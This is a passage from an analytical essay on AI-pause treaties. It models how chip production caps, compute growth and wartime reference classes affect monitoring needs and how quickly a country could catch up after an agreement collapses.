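Gan then works out when an agreement stops being worthwhile. With less time to respond, governments need more intensive monitoring to deter cheating, but each will accept only as much monitoring as the agreement is worth to it. On Gan's illustrative figures, the monitoring needed reaches the most that governments would accept 18.9 months into the pause, when the response time has fallen to 6.9 months. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, this would happen 10.9 months into the pause.

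### What changes if production is also capped

Gan's result depends on computing power growing during the pause. If a treaty allowed only enough production to replace worn-out chips, the stock would stay constant and the response time would stop shrinking. Setting growth to zero in Gan's equation for the follower, with the other values unchanged, gives a catch-up time of about 15 months whenever the follower resumes. That is well above 6.9 months, so on Gan's figures the agreement would not run out of time. If all production were banned, the stock would shrink and the response time would grow.

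A limit on yearly output that allowed more chips than were needed to replace old ones would have an intermediate effect. If a country with 10 million H100-equivalents could add a net 2 million a year, its stock would grow by 20% in the first year and about 17% in the second. The response time would still shrink, but far more slowly than if the stock quadrupled every year.

When the cap ends, growth resumes only as fast as the plants allow. Suppose the example country still owns 10 million H100-equivalents. In the first year it adds about 10% to them in the running state and about 3% in the converted state, compared with 300% in Gan's model. At the two lower rates, the catch-up time after such a collapse would stay close to 15 months at first, if the leader remained paused, and existing chips would matter much more than new ones. If the treaty had also destroyed existing chips, the 270,000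 that a converted country made in its first year would be nearly all it had.

A production cap may also reduce the benefit of pausing AI development. The companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that a lab which pauses while computing power grows can afterwards move through the more dangerous levels of capability faster, and so spends less time at each. In its scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk of catastrophe, but later avoids 0.201. Without growth in computing power, a pause in which researchers learn nothing only adds exposure.

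That saving depends on the assumption that danger builds up with time spent at each level. If faster progress is disproportionately dangerous, as the paper acknowledges it might be, the growth would add risk. The AI Futures Project has warned of very fast progress once an agreement ends and unused computing power becomes available. After an uncontrolled collapse, the danger from speed seems more pressing than the danger from time spent at each level, because several governments would be racing and none would want to stop for safety checks.

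### Whether one surge is enough data

The commercial ramp happened only once, so nobody knows how much the growth rate would vary if something similar happened again. This is a good reason to distrust the naive forecast. Epoch AI's confidence interval around its earlier estimate does not address this problem, because it covers only uncertainty about how fast supply grew after 2022.

Splitting the record by company or production stage provides fewer independent cases than it appears to, because TSMC's packaging, SK Hynix's memory and Nvidia's sales, which all grew quickly after 2022, served the same customers and were often tied to the same chips. Huawei is a more useful second case because a different government backed it and it had worse access to suppliers, although it still relied on foreign dies and memory for most of its growth.

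The model relies on the surge for fewer inputs than the naive forecast does. Its construction times, tool deliveries and wafer cycle times come from many plants over many years. The surge is the main source for only one input, the growth factor of 1.85 after new lines open. Varying that factor from 1.3 to 2.1 gives the converted country between 2.5 and 3.7 million chips in three years. Over five years or more, the objection is much harder to answer, and a forecast should give a several-fold range.

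### Whether wartime output is a better guide

A state-directed expansion looks more like a war economy than a market boom, because the government places the orders, accepts waste, and can convert whole industries to a new product. On this view, an analyst should start from American aircraft production in the Second World War as the reference class (the past cases used for a forecast) and disregard the AI chip boom.

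Using the American wartime growth factor of 2.1 would raise the converted country's three-year total only slightly, from 3.3 million to 3.7 million. The choice of wartime country makes a bigger difference, since Britain's factor of 1.3 would lower the total to 2.5 million. People who recommend the wartime comparison usually have the United States in mind, but a state under sanctions for breaking a treaty might have neither a large spare industry nor willing suppliers.

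The American figures also include preparation, because British and French orders had already paid for some of the factories. An analyst who took the wartime rate and then raised it to account for stored tools would count the same advantage twice. The commercial rate carries a similar risk of double counting, because TSMC started work early on its Zhunan plant.

War production is a better guide than the chip industry's record to how much capacity a government can gain by converting other industries, and to how long officials take to learn to allocate scarce materials. In the model, conversion mostly raises the starting capacity *K*, the input that matters most. But the chip industry's record is much better evidence than any war for how long a memory line takes to qualify, how many of its stacks will work, and how long tools take to arrive.
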